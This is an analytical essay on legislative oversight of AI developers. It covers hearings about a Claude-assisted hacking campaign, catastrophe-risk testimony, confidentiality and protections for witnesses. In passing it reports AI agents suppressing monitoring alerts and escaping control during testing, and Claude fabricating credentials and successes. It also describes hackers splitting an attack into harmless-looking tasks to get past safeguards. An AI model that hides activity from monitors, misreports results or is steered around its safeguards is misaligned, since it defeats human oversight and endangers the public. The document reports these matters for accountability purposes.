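The last version turns an estimate about one campaign into a claim about cyberattacks in general. The first two also differ. If, for example, Claude had carried out 900 routine scans and people had made 100 difficult decisions, Claude would have done 90 per cent of the tasks but perhaps much less of the skilled work. Graham's written statement also contained a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Ten out of eleven is about 91 per cent, so the two estimates roughly agree. They may be the same estimate in two forms, though, and no member asked how Anthropic had counted.

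The written statement also included two important qualifications. Claude often made things up, including credentials and successes, so the hackers had to spend time checking its work. And the attack used no fundamentally new techniques. Graham left both points out of his spoken summary, though he mentioned the lack of new techniques when answering the first question. A member who hadn't read the written statement would have thought the attack more impressive than Anthropic's own evidence supported.

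Graham then made policy recommendations: government testing of models, better sharing of information about threats, and more AI tools for defenders. These were not findings, but they were close to his team's work. He also said that the United States had to keep its advantage in computing power, and warned of what could happen if advanced chips reached the Chinese Communist Party. In his written statement, he openly defended restrictions on chip exports and warned against relaxing them.

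Graham made a causal argument connecting the incident to export controls. He wrote that the hackers had used an American model because American policy had limited China's access to chips, and that their use of it had allowed Anthropic to catch them. That may be right, but his team tests what models can do, which doesn't show how much chip restrictions have held back Chinese developers. In the same statement he wrote that many available models could soon carry out such an attack, which suggests that hackers wouldn't need Claude for long. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions. Members needed to treat his argument as his employer's position, supported by some relevant technical knowledge, rather than as a finding of the investigation.

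Legislators mostly encouraged Graham to go beyond technical evidence. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, asked how advanced chips would help China's AI and whether they would threaten American security. Graham replied that Chinese developers with similar computing power could train models equally good at hacking, and that Americans would find the attacks harder to detect. This inference was partly within his field. Thanedar then asked the panel whether their companies depended on skilled immigrants and how the Trump administration's policies had affected hiring. Graham said that immigration was "not my issue area" and spoke only about his own team's need to hire the best people.

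Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked whether anyone on the panel wanted to defend the president's decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. He named Graham among those who might answer, but Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, replied. No witness had taken part in the decision, and Magaziner had made his own opinion clear. He then asked, more usefully, why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to detect the attack. Graham explained that the hackers had hidden where their traffic came from, split the attack into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model. Magaziner could have asked which of the three had caused most of the delay, but he moved on to regulation.

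Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a person or software had found the attack. Graham said automated detection had prompted a human investigation. Of the eight members who asked questions, only Magaziner and Luttrell asked how Anthropic had detected the campaign, although the campaign was the reason the company was invited.

Other members asked about matters the witnesses couldn't know. Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma asked which division of the Department of Homeland Security deserved special thanks, and Dale Strong of Alabama asked what the department and its cybersecurity agency could see of such incidents. Graham told both that he didn't know. He then gave Strong a policy recommendation instead, that companies and government share more information. An official from the agency could have answered, but none was on the panel. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote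 in his opening statement that he hoped to hear from the agency soon.

One witness clearly evaded a policy question. Magaziner asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails and suggested that the country should set a minimum standard. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security engineering, answered by describing a security framework that Google had published. Magaziner had no time left to ask whether Google wanted the law to require it.

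Members had good reason to ask about policy. They were looking for ideas for legislation, and Graham had come as Anthropic's representative with recommendations in his statement. But asking him about immigration or the organisation of a government department left less time to ask how he knew that the figure was 80 to 90 per cent.

After the hearing, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, asked Graham in writing how AI safety measures could keep up with quantum computing. Graham recommended stronger export controls and called keeping advanced computing power from authoritarian countries "the single most important structural safeguard we have". This was a legitimate answer because Walkinshaw had asked for recommendations. But it was much more categorical than anything Graham had said aloud about chips, and no member could question him about it.

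### The New York City Council hearing of 5 October 2026

Ten months later Graham testified under oath again, this time to the New York City Council. He was the only company witness listed in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) who led technical work. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill, who both worked on AI policy.

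According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Speaker Julie Menin asked each witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Answering required a very hard inference, and most of the witnesses worked on policy.

Dwyer answered, "I don't know." She added that she didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She also said that companies shouldn't train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could control them. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". I think that was a harsh description of "I don't know", which was probably true. The rest of the answer was a policy position, and it made the missing estimate more important. If a 1 per cent chance is unacceptable, OpenAI needs some reason to believe the chance is lower,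 and Menin could have asked what that reason was.

The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported the other answers in Spanish. Graham said that Anthropic had worked for four years on quantifying risks, including biological and cyber risks, and that the process was intricate. He said the company published reports on how likely it thought certain threats were, and called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the work. The newspaper quoted no figure from him, but his answer was still the most useful to a committee, which could get the reports, find the estimates and ask how Anthropic had arrived at them.

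Cahill described Meta's safety system as having several layers and said he didn't want to be imprecise. A careful scientist who said this would normally also give a range or explain why they couldn't be precise. Cahill, as reported, did neither. Since he worked on legislation, he may not have known more, in which case he could have named the person at Meta who did.

Friend said that Google used specific frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities, but that predicting catastrophic risk was not a perfect science. She also said there was not yet a sufficiently rigorous scientific basis for assigning precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks. Her answer at least gave a reason, but the reason was a claim about the state of the science, made by a policy director. Menin had asked for a number without requiring it to be precise, and a Google scientist might have been able to say whether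 a rough range was possible.

Menin concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of "something cataclysmic happening" and called the answers "troubling at best", as Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports. This fairly described what she had heard, but it didn't show that the companies had no estimates, since Graham had just said that Anthropic published some for particular threats.

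The former employees were less reluctant to give estimates. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, told the Council it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He was speaking only for himself, but this is also an estimate, and committees should ask the same follow-up questions about its basis. They shouldn't assume that a witness who gives a high number is being candid, or that one who declines to give a number is hiding something.

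The company witnesses did better on policy, as one would expect from people whose job is writing it. Dwyer acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough, and said that OpenAI supported regulation specifically for the most advanced models. Friend supported a comprehensive federal framework. These answers were relevant because the Council was considering several bills, including one to require outside approval of AI systems used in the city.

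Edwards (2026), in *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs*, accused the witnesses of talking about diseases to evade questions about safety. The hope that AI will help cure diseases is relevant when a council weighs benefits against risks, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risks. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, so council members had plenty of time to ask follow-up questions.

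### "Was it safe?"

"Was it safe?" is the question legislators most want to ask, and it combines nearly all six kinds. Suppose a company releases a model and criminals use it to attack a hospital. The question might mean whether the company's tests had found any danger, whether the model was below the written threshold, or whether somebody was right to accept the remaining risk. An evaluator could answer yes in the first two senses and still think the release was a mistake.

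A company can also use the word "safe" to avoid a specific commitment. Menin asked the four witnesses in New York to commit, under oath, not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models that it did not consider safe. She added that the company worked with outside evaluators and the American and British governments, and that it had delayed releases before. An outsider could verify whether a model had failed a test, but Dwyer's answer depended on OpenAI's own judgment.

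Dwyer may have had a good reason, but she could have stated it. A model can fail a test because the test is badly designed, and a company that promised to obey every outside evaluation would let any outsider block its products. A member who hears "safe" in an answer should ask which harms the company tested for, what it found, what risk remained and who accepted it.

### "How likely is catastrophe?"

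A witness can't give a useful estimate of the probability of a catastrophe until somebody defines the term. It could mean a thousand deaths or the end of humanity, within a year or within a century, caused by one company's model or by anybody's. An evaluator who studies biological weapons might have a reasoned estimate of how much a particular model would help an amateur build one, but know no more than an informed member of the public about the chance of human extinction.

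A committee could start by asking how likely the company thinks it is that its current model will help someone kill more than a thousand people in the next year, and whether it has ever written down an estimate. If it has, the witness can explain whether the figure came from test results, historical records, expert opinion or a risk model with many assumptions. If it hasn't, the accountable executive should explain how the company compares the risk with its standard for release.

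The evaluator could then reasonably answer "I don't know." That answer would be worse from the executive, who must have decided that the risk was low enough, with or without a numerical estimate. The committee may also be interested in a personal guess, but the witness should label it as one so that the press doesn't attribute it to the company.

### "Would you have released it?"

A British civil servant who was asked whether they agreed with a minister's decision would have to decline to answer. No such rule protects an engineer at an AI developer who is asked whether she agrees with her company's safety decision. If she says yes, it sounds like loyalty to the company, and if she says no, her answer will be the day's main news story. She may also know too little to judge the decision if she tested for only one kind of risk.

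The best argument for asking a technical witness whether a release was right is that her doubts may be the most important thing the committee can learn. If three of the five people who tested a model thought the company should have waited, legislators would want to know. But they can find this out by asking what she recommended at the time, to whom, and what reply she got. She then describes events, possibly with an email to support her account, instead of judging the release in hindsight. Whether she may keep that advice confidential is a separate question.

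A member can also ask the witness what test result would have led her to recommend against release. If she says none would have, then the test could not have changed her recommendation.

The executive who approved the release has no such excuse, so the committee can ask him whether he would approve it again, knowing what he knows now. He might reasonably say that the decision was right on the evidence he had, and the committee can then go through that evidence with him.

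### Value judgements inside a threshold

All of this assumes that a witness can separate a technical result from a judgement about what is acceptable. There is a serious argument that she can't, a general version of which the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953. He argued that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science, because they have to decide whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

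Thresholds for AI models involve many such judgements. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, and nothing in the science of AI explains why it should start there rather than at hundreds. When the company treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule that out, it has chosen to risk too much caution rather than too little. An evaluator who tells a committee that a model was "below High" is also passing on all these judgements.

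Three years after Rudner, another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. A witness can do something similar by stating the threshold and the result separately. Suppose her team gave a model 50 hacking tasks and decided beforehand that solving 30 would indicate a dangerous level of ability. If the model solved 27, she can tell the committee both numbers without defending either the choice of 30 or the decision to release. A member who thinks the threshold should have been 20 can then dispute the company's standard while accepting her measurement.

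Rudner had anticipated this reply. Settling on a probability also requires judging that the evidence is good enough, so values enter at that earlier stage. The same applies to the 50 tasks. Perhaps the team gave the model ten attempts at each, and with a hundred it would have solved 33. Somebody may have chosen ten because more attempts would have delayed the release by two weeks. If so, that person weighed a possible danger against a delay, and nobody could tell that from the score of 27 alone.

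I think Jeffrey's approach still works well enough for a hearing, provided the witness also discloses the choices that could have moved the result across the threshold. She can say that the model had ten attempts at each task and that its score was still rising when the team stopped. Nobody can give testimony free of values, so the committee needs to know where the judgements are. Members can then disagree with those judgements without having to dispute the test.

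Stating the result separately works less well when the threshold isn't numerical, because whether a model makes existing routes to severe harm "considerably easier" is entirely a judgement. The committee should then ask the people who made that judgement what evidence they relied on, whether any of them disagreed, and what finding would have changed their minds.

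## What a witness may decline to say and when a session should be closed

An evaluator may be able to explain a test score and the judgements behind it but have reasons not to. Her employer may regard the test as a trade secret, its lawyers may be preparing for a lawsuit, or the details might help a hacker. A court would accept some of these reasons, but legislative committees mostly treat them as requests they can grant or refuse.

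### Who rules on a refusal

Congress does not consider itself bound by common-law privileges, the rules judges developed to let people withhold certain evidence from a court, such as conversations with their lawyers. It argues that those rules exist for trials and that the Constitution lets each chamber write its own. In practice, the chair or the committee decides whether to accept each claim of privilege. The Supreme Court cast some doubt on Congress's view in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), remarking that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep such privileges. But the case was about a president's financial records and its outcome did not depend on that remark, so committees still hold to their position. Committees must respect constitutional rights, above all the Fifth Amendment, which lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of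 a crime.

A witness before a House of Commons committee must answer any question the committee insists on. According to *Erskine May*, the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, she cannot refuse on the grounds that she fears a lawsuit, has sworn an oath of secrecy, received the information in confidence as a lawyer, or might incriminate herself. In practice, though, committees seldom press a witness who has a sensible reason not to answer.

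The Australian Senate's *Rights and responsibilities of witnesses before Senate committees* explains that a witness can object to a question on any ground but must be prepared to justify the objection fully. Unless the committee drops the question at once, its members discuss in private how relevant and important the answer is. If they insist on an answer, they must give the witness their reasons, and they normally hear the answer in private. If she still refuses, they report her to the Senate.

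British and Australian witnesses have less need to keep silent than American ones, because what they tell a committee cannot normally be used against them in their own country's courts. *Chapter 17* of the Australian Senate's guide to procedure notes that a witness cannot even be prosecuted for making a false sworn declaration for a committee, though the Senate can still punish her for misleading it. Congress gives its witnesses no such general protection, so a prosecutor or a company suing a witness's employer can usually quote her testimony.

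### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, such as a developer's method of training a model. No company has a right to withhold one from Congress. Senate rules allow a committee to close a session to protect some trade secrets. The House's general rule on closing hearings lists national security, sensitive law enforcement information and disclosures that would break a law or House rule, so a House committee is more likely to hear a trade secret in a private interview. British and Australian committees also decide for themselves, and can accept a confidential written answer.

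The witness should have to identify the secret and explain how a competitor could use it. A developer could probably do this for a training method but could hardly do it for a test score, because nobody can copy a model by learning that it solved 27 of 50 hacking tasks. Companies still have some reason for caution, because they could not sue a legislator in any of the three countries for reading a secret aloud in the chamber.

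Committees usually let a witness withhold details that could endanger the public, since no member wants to be blamed for a cyberattack, but this is a courtesy rather than a privilege. The witness should explain how the detail would help an attacker and whether the weakness still exists. If a government has classified the information, an American engineer with a security clearance could commit a crime by revealing it at a public hearing, so she should name the agency that classified it and leave the committee to negotiate with that agency. Members of Congress do not need clearances to hear classified information, but their staff do. In Britain and Australia, specialised intelligence committees handle most secret material.

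### Legal advice

After a serious incident, a developer's lawyers often run the internal investigation, partly so that the company can claim legal professional privilege (attorney-client privilege in the United States) over the results. Committees in all three countries reserve the right to reject the claim, but they often accept it if the company lists the documents and shows that each one records a request for legal advice or the advice itself. The privilege normally belongs to the company, so an engineer cannot give it up on her own.

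Attorney-client privilege also covers less than companies sometimes suggest. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who told a lawyer that an alarm had sounded at 3 a.m. can decline to repeat that conversation, but she cannot use the privilege to avoid telling a member when the alarm sounded.

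A company that voluntarily gives Congress a privileged document may lose the right to withhold it in court. American judges are more forgiving if the company objected and handed the document over only under compulsion. A lawyer who demands a subpoena may therefore be protecting the client's position in another case and have little objection to the committee seeing the document.

According to the Australian Senate, a lawyer who addresses a Senate committee becomes a witness like any other and cannot claim the privilege.

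### Self-incrimination

In *Quinn v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fifth Amendment applies to congressional hearings and that a witness can invoke it without using particular wording. She must reasonably fear that her answer could help a prosecutor, but she does not have to admit to a crime or explain the danger in detail, because that would defeat the purpose of the protection. Innocent people can also invoke the Fifth Amendment.

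The right against self-incrimination belongs to people, not companies, so an employee who keeps company records must hand them over in response to a valid subpoena even if they incriminate her. She must also attend if the subpoena orders her to, and she generally has to claim the right separately for each question.

Congress can overcome a refusal by giving the witness immunity. A committee needs a two-thirds vote of its members and then a court order. The witness must then answer, but prosecutors cannot use her testimony or anything they learn from it against her. Immunity can therefore undermine a later prosecution. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced the trial witnesses.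 A committee should weigh this risk before it gives immunity to someone who approved a dangerous test.

A British or Australian committee can insist that a witness answer a question even if the answer would be incriminating. In January 1992 Ian and Kevin Maxwell, sons of the late newspaper owner Robert Maxwell, refused to answer a Commons committee's questions about money missing from his companies' pension funds. Their lawyers argued that answering could prejudice a criminal trial. The House never punished them for refusing, and a jury acquitted both men in 1996.

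### Lawsuits and confidentiality agreements

Pending litigation does not by itself excuse a witness from answering questions in Congress, though witnesses often cite it. Harry Sinclair, an oil executive, did so in 1924 when he refused to answer senators' questions about his lease of a government oil reserve. The Supreme Court upheld his contempt conviction in 1929, reasoning that lawsuits over the same facts did not reduce the Senate's power to gather information for legislation. A witness can still ask the chair to postpone a question, and should then identify the case and explain what harm an answer would do.

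The House of Commons instead has a *sub judice* rule, under which members and committees avoid discussing cases that are active in British courts, though the chair can allow exceptions. The rule does not cover American lawsuits, so OpenAI could not rely on it in London to avoid questions about a case in San Francisco.

If a witness gives an Australian committee evidence that matters to a trial, parliamentary privilege may prevent the court from examining it, so a committee that tries to help a prosecution could make it harder. The Australian Senate therefore advises committees to consider sending people with such evidence to the police or the courts, and says that it is preferable not to publish the evidence.

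A confidentiality agreement does not entitle a witness to defy a committee's order in any of the three countries. The witness should show the committee the relevant clause, and the committee may agree to hear the evidence in private. In 2018 Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, told a Commons committee about an agreement that had barred her from discussing his conduct. Parliamentary privilege protected her testimony. In the United States, an employee who volunteers information has less protection against a claim for breach of contract than one who answers a subpoena, so she may want to be subpoenaed. Some Australian witnesses ask for a summons for the same reason. The Australian Senate says they are mistaken, because the law protects them equally without one, but committees agree to these requests anyway.

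### What counts as harm in the Australian Senate

The Australian Senate has thought harder than most legislatures about what a refusal should contain, mainly because of its arguments with ministers. Twomey (2017), a constitutional lawyer, describes how the Senate would not accept that a paper could be withheld because it was a "working document" or contained advice to government, unless somebody could identify a particular harm to the public interest. It also rejected the excuse that disclosure would "confuse the public debate".

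In 2003 the Australian Senate resolved that it and its committees would accept a claim of commercial confidentiality only if a minister made it and explained its basis, including any commercial harm that disclosure might cause. An official can therefore no longer refuse to reveal the price of a government contract just because the contract is marked "commercial-in-confidence".

A second order, of 13 May 2009, covers claims of public interest immunity, in which the government argues that disclosure would harm the public. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 109* lists it among the key documents for officials to know before appearing. The official must state a recognised ground for withholding the information. If the committee or any senator asks, the official must refer the matter to the minister, who must specify the harm or provide the information. The minister must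 also say whether the harm would occur even if the committee were told in private. If not, the committee has a good case for hearing the evidence in private.

Both orders were written for information held by government. If a scientist at an Australian government institute had tested an OpenAI model, she would have to follow the 2009 order, while an OpenAI engineer at the same hearing would make an ordinary objection under the Senate's witness rules. But the committee could ask the engineer the same questions, in which case "It's confidential" would be an incomplete answer from either of them.

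The orders do not provide an independent judge of whether the harm is real, so a minister can exaggerate it, and senators who want to embarrass the minister can dismiss it. Most senators also could not tell whether a technical detail of an AI test would help an attacker, so they would need an adviser who could.

### A result that informs the public and helps an attacker

Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a copy of a records system that many hospitals use. It succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts by exploiting a flaw that the manufacturer has not fixed. The evaluators had decided beforehand that four successes would indicate a dangerous level of ability. They also find a way to word requests so that the released version of the model answers ones it would otherwise refuse.

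| Information | Who should hear it |
|---|---|
| The score, the danger level and the number of attempts | The public |
| When the team found the flaw and when it warned the manufacturer | The public, without the product's name |
| The product's name and the part of it that is weak | The committee in closed session, then the public once hospitals have installed a fix |
| How the wording works in general and how long it took to find | The committee in closed session |
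| The exact wording and the attack code | A cleared staff member or technical adviser, and only if the committee doubts the result |

Even the score helps an attacker a little, because it shows that such a flaw exists. But hackers already assume that hospital software has flaws, and patients have a strong interest in knowing that a model on sale can find them. The exact wording, by contrast, would be useful to a criminal within minutes and would tell a legislator almost nothing more than a general description would.

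The first two rows are also the ones that could embarrass the company, especially if it waited three weeks to warn the manufacturer. A lawyer who says "the test" is too sensitive to discuss may be right about the last row but have no good reason to withhold the first. Members should ask the lawyer which part is sensitive.

A software flaw becomes less dangerous once people install the fix, so the committee can set a date for publishing more about it. Security researchers often give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A set date would not work for a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can issue a fix for human biology. The committee may have to keep the test method secret indefinitely, though it could still publish the score.

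If only cleared staff can hear the most dangerous details, the people who hear them may not understand the test, because a clearance shows only that a government trusts someone with secrets. An adviser with experience of hacking evaluations would be more useful than several cleared lawyers.

### Two investigations that reward silence

A witness from OpenAI now has to consider audiences beyond the committee questioning her. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency requested marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency uses such subpoenas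 to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue. Citing a single unnamed source, Curi also reports that it planned to compel top executives to testify.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. No court has ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. The spokesperson also said the lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a challenge every major developer faces (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

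In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. He cites its report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, and its admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also quotes a warning by current and former employees about the loss of control over AI. A lawyer who reads the complaint will probably advise the next witness to volunteer less information.

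A careful witness might hesitate over a simple question because the answer could increase the penalties in a lawsuit. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Testimony such as "we knew the monitoring was weak when we told customers it was strong" could therefore cost far more than any fine for contempt.

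An engineer may also worry about her own liability. Bonta sued 100 unnamed "Does" alongside two OpenAI organisations, and he may add real names later. Californian plaintiffs routinely include such placeholders, so this is weak evidence that he wants to sue engineers. Both proceedings are civil, and fear of civil penalties alone does not let her invoke the Fifth Amendment. She would have to fear a criminal case, perhaps under the hacking laws.

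A witness's testimony could still harm her employer. In a federal court, the FTC could generally use an employee's statement about her own work against the company that employed her when she made it. California's courts usually require proof that the company authorised the person to speak for it, which would be easier to show for a chief strategy officer than for an engineer who testified under subpoena. The California lawsuit also covers the breaches of Australian government websites for which Jason Kwon apologised in Sydney. Australian law prevents courts there from using his testimony against him, but a judge in San Francisco might not feel bound by it.

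Some witnesses speak despite legal danger. Kwon made his admissions within about a week of the FTC confirming that it was investigating. Saying little also carries a risk. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's view that nobody knows the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions.

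A committee can somewhat reduce the legal risk of answering candidly. It can start with facts the company has already published or given to a regulator, since repeating them adds little risk. It can also take sensitive answers in closed session, because neither the FTC nor California can normally obtain the transcript unless Congress releases it. Questions about what OpenAI's customers were entitled to believe are better left to the court.

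### The private briefings of April and May 2026

In late April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on their new models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had withheld its model, Mythos Preview, from public release, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. The public learned about the briefings from a committee aide, who called them "proactive engagement", and from short statements by the companies. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chair, said that such meetings helped make sure "Congress is asking the right questions".

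In May, Anthropic executives showed committee members Mythos finding and reasoning through software flaws. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* relied on two unnamed people, an aide who attended and a person familiar with the demonstration. The aide said the demonstration had reinforced how urgent it was to give federal agencies access to the most advanced American models.

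There is a good case for closing a demonstration like this one. Criminals could exploit an unfixed flaw shown on a public video feed, and members can learn more from watching a model work than from hearing a witness describe it. After a separate briefing on models with their safeguards removed, Representative August Pfluger told reporters that what he had seen was "very scary" and called for guardrails. An ordinary hearing might not have affected him that way.

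But the May meeting covered much more than flaws. Members asked about Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department and discussed how to keep advanced chips from China. Neither subject obviously needed secrecy. The aide concluded that agencies should have access to the best models, which suited Anthropic because it makes one of them. The aide may be right, but outsiders could not see how many flaws Mythos had found, how much help it needed, or whether anyone had challenged the executives.

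### The closed forums of 2023

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, have opposed closed sessions for years. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives and others talked to senators. That June, Hickok, Rotenberg and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to ask him to release the briefing materials and open future meetings. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write that he kept the forums closed and that the Senate released no comprehensive record of them. They want his successor to commit to public hearings early in 2027, with workers, teachers and independent scientists among the witnesses.

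Their strongest point is that secrecy kept the press and the public from testing what the executives told the senators. The forums were mostly about policy, such as how AI would affect jobs and elections, so closing them did little to protect anyone from an attacker.

Hickok and Rotenberg are less convincing when they argue that the closed doors helped to sink AI legislation. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and Congress regularly fails to pass bills even after many public hearings. They also cite the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a model of openness. The commission held important public hearings, but it also questioned President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney together in private, without an oath or a recording. Its experience supports mixing public and private evidence more than banning closed sessions.

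The criticism applies only partly to the 2026 briefings. A live hacking demonstration has a security reason to be closed that doesn't apply to a forum on jobs. That reason doesn't apply to the discussion of chips afterwards either, and the committee could have moved that discussion to a public hearing the next day.

### Publishing what can be published

A committee that wants neither to broadcast everything nor to rely on an anonymous aide can hold a closed session with a transcript, then publish a summary or the transcript with the dangerous passages removed. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which examines the spy agencies, similarly prints asterisks in its reports where it has left out secret material, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

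The committee should agree on the terms before the session starts. The session could begin in public, where the witness would identify the subjects she wants to discuss privately and the harm that publicity would cause. Members would then close the session for those subjects only. Afterwards the company could propose cuts to the transcript and give a reason for each. The committee should make the final decision, with advice from someone who knows how attacks work, because a company with that power would be tempted to remove the embarrassing parts along with the dangerous ones.

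A summary is quicker and safer than a transcript, but the majority's staff usually write it, and they may leave out an answer that hurts their party's case. Letting the senior minority member read it first and add a short dissent would reduce that risk. Even a one-page summary of the Mythos demonstration could have covered who presented it, how many flaws the model found, how much human help it received, and which questions the executives declined to answer, without being of much use to a hacker.

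Witnesses also need to know that their private testimony may later become public. The Australian Senate requires committees to warn them that it may publish such testimony. The warning may make an engineer more guarded, but she would have more reason to complain if she found out only when a newspaper reported what she had said.

The compromise of questioning witnesses in private and publishing the transcripts later fails most often because of delay. In September 2018 the House Intelligence Committee voted to release more than 50 transcripts of its private interviews about Russian interference in the 2016 election. It published them in May 2020, after a long review for classified information and disputes over who should see them first. An AI developer may release several models in 20 months, so a committee questioning one about a safety decision should set a publication deadline measured in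 weeks and release the undisputed passages even if the rest are still in dispute.

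## Protecting employees who give evidence

An employee who testifies may face a lawsuit or prosecution over what she said, her employer may dismiss her or withhold her shares, and the public may blame her for a decision other people made. These harms need different remedies, because a rule that keeps her testimony out of court does not protect her job, and compensation for dismissal does not repair her reputation.

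### Lawsuits over what a witness said

Article 9 of the English Bill of Rights of 1689 keeps committee evidence out of British courts, and section 16 of Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 sets out the same rule for the federal parliament. Therefore, if an engineer tells a committee in London or Canberra that her manager ignored a warning, the manager cannot sue her for defamation in that country for that testimony.

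But she should be careful about repeating the accusation elsewhere. In 2011 Lord Triesman, a former chairman of English football's governing body, told a Commons committee that several senior officials of FIFA, which runs the World Cup, had asked for favours in return for their votes. He later discussed the allegations with a lawyer who was reviewing them for the governing body, and one of the officials sued him over that conversation. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in 2014, partly because Triesman had done little more than refer to his evidence. A witness who added new details in a television interview would have a much weaker defence.

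Witnesses before Congress lack this privilege, but American courts generally dismiss defamation claims over testimony that has some relation to the subject of the hearing. An engineer has more reason to worry about trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. She could probably rely on this law if she described a suspicious training method to committee staff in private, but not if she did so on television.

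An engineer who testifies to an Australian committee by video from San Francisco has the least certain protection, because her employer would sue her in California.

### Laws against punishing a witness

| Law | Does testimony to a legislature count? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892, UK | Yes, to a committee of either House of Parliament | In force |
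| Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, section 12, Australia | Yes, to either federal house or its committees | In force |
| Federal obstruction and witness-tampering laws, US | Yes, if someone uses threats to influence testimony to Congress; a later dismissal is doubtful | In force |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act 2002, US | Yes, to Congress, if it concerns fraud or breaches of securities rules at a listed company | In force |
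| SB 53, California | Possibly to Congress; the law does not list state or city legislatures | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US | Yes, to Congress | A bill, which lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |

The British Act was a response to the dismissal of John Hood, a stationmaster who told a Commons committee in 1891 about the long hours that railway staff worked. The House summoned the men responsible at his employer, the Cambrian Railways, and admonished them in April 1892. Parliament passed the Act later that year. It makes it a crime to threaten, punish or injure someone for giving evidence, unless the evidence was in bad faith. The maximum prison sentence is three months, and a court that convicts an employer can also order compensation for lost wages or a lost position.

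But an engineer in London gets that compensation only if a criminal court first convicts her employer, and prosecutions seem to be very rare. An employment tribunal would probably help her more. Since 2014, British whistleblowing law has listed members of Parliament among the people to whom workers can report certain kinds of wrongdoing. A worker who wins a whistleblowing case at a tribunal can receive uncapped compensation, and she does not have to prove her case beyond reasonable doubt.

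Section 12 of the Australian Act is broader. It covers evidence a person plans to give as well as evidence already given, and it bars employers from depriving the person of "any benefit", which could include a bonus or a grant of shares. An individual who breaks it can be imprisoned for up to six months, and a company can be fined. Even without a prosecution, Australian Senate committees must investigate any sign that someone has punished or improperly influenced a witness, and report to the Senate if the facts confirm it.

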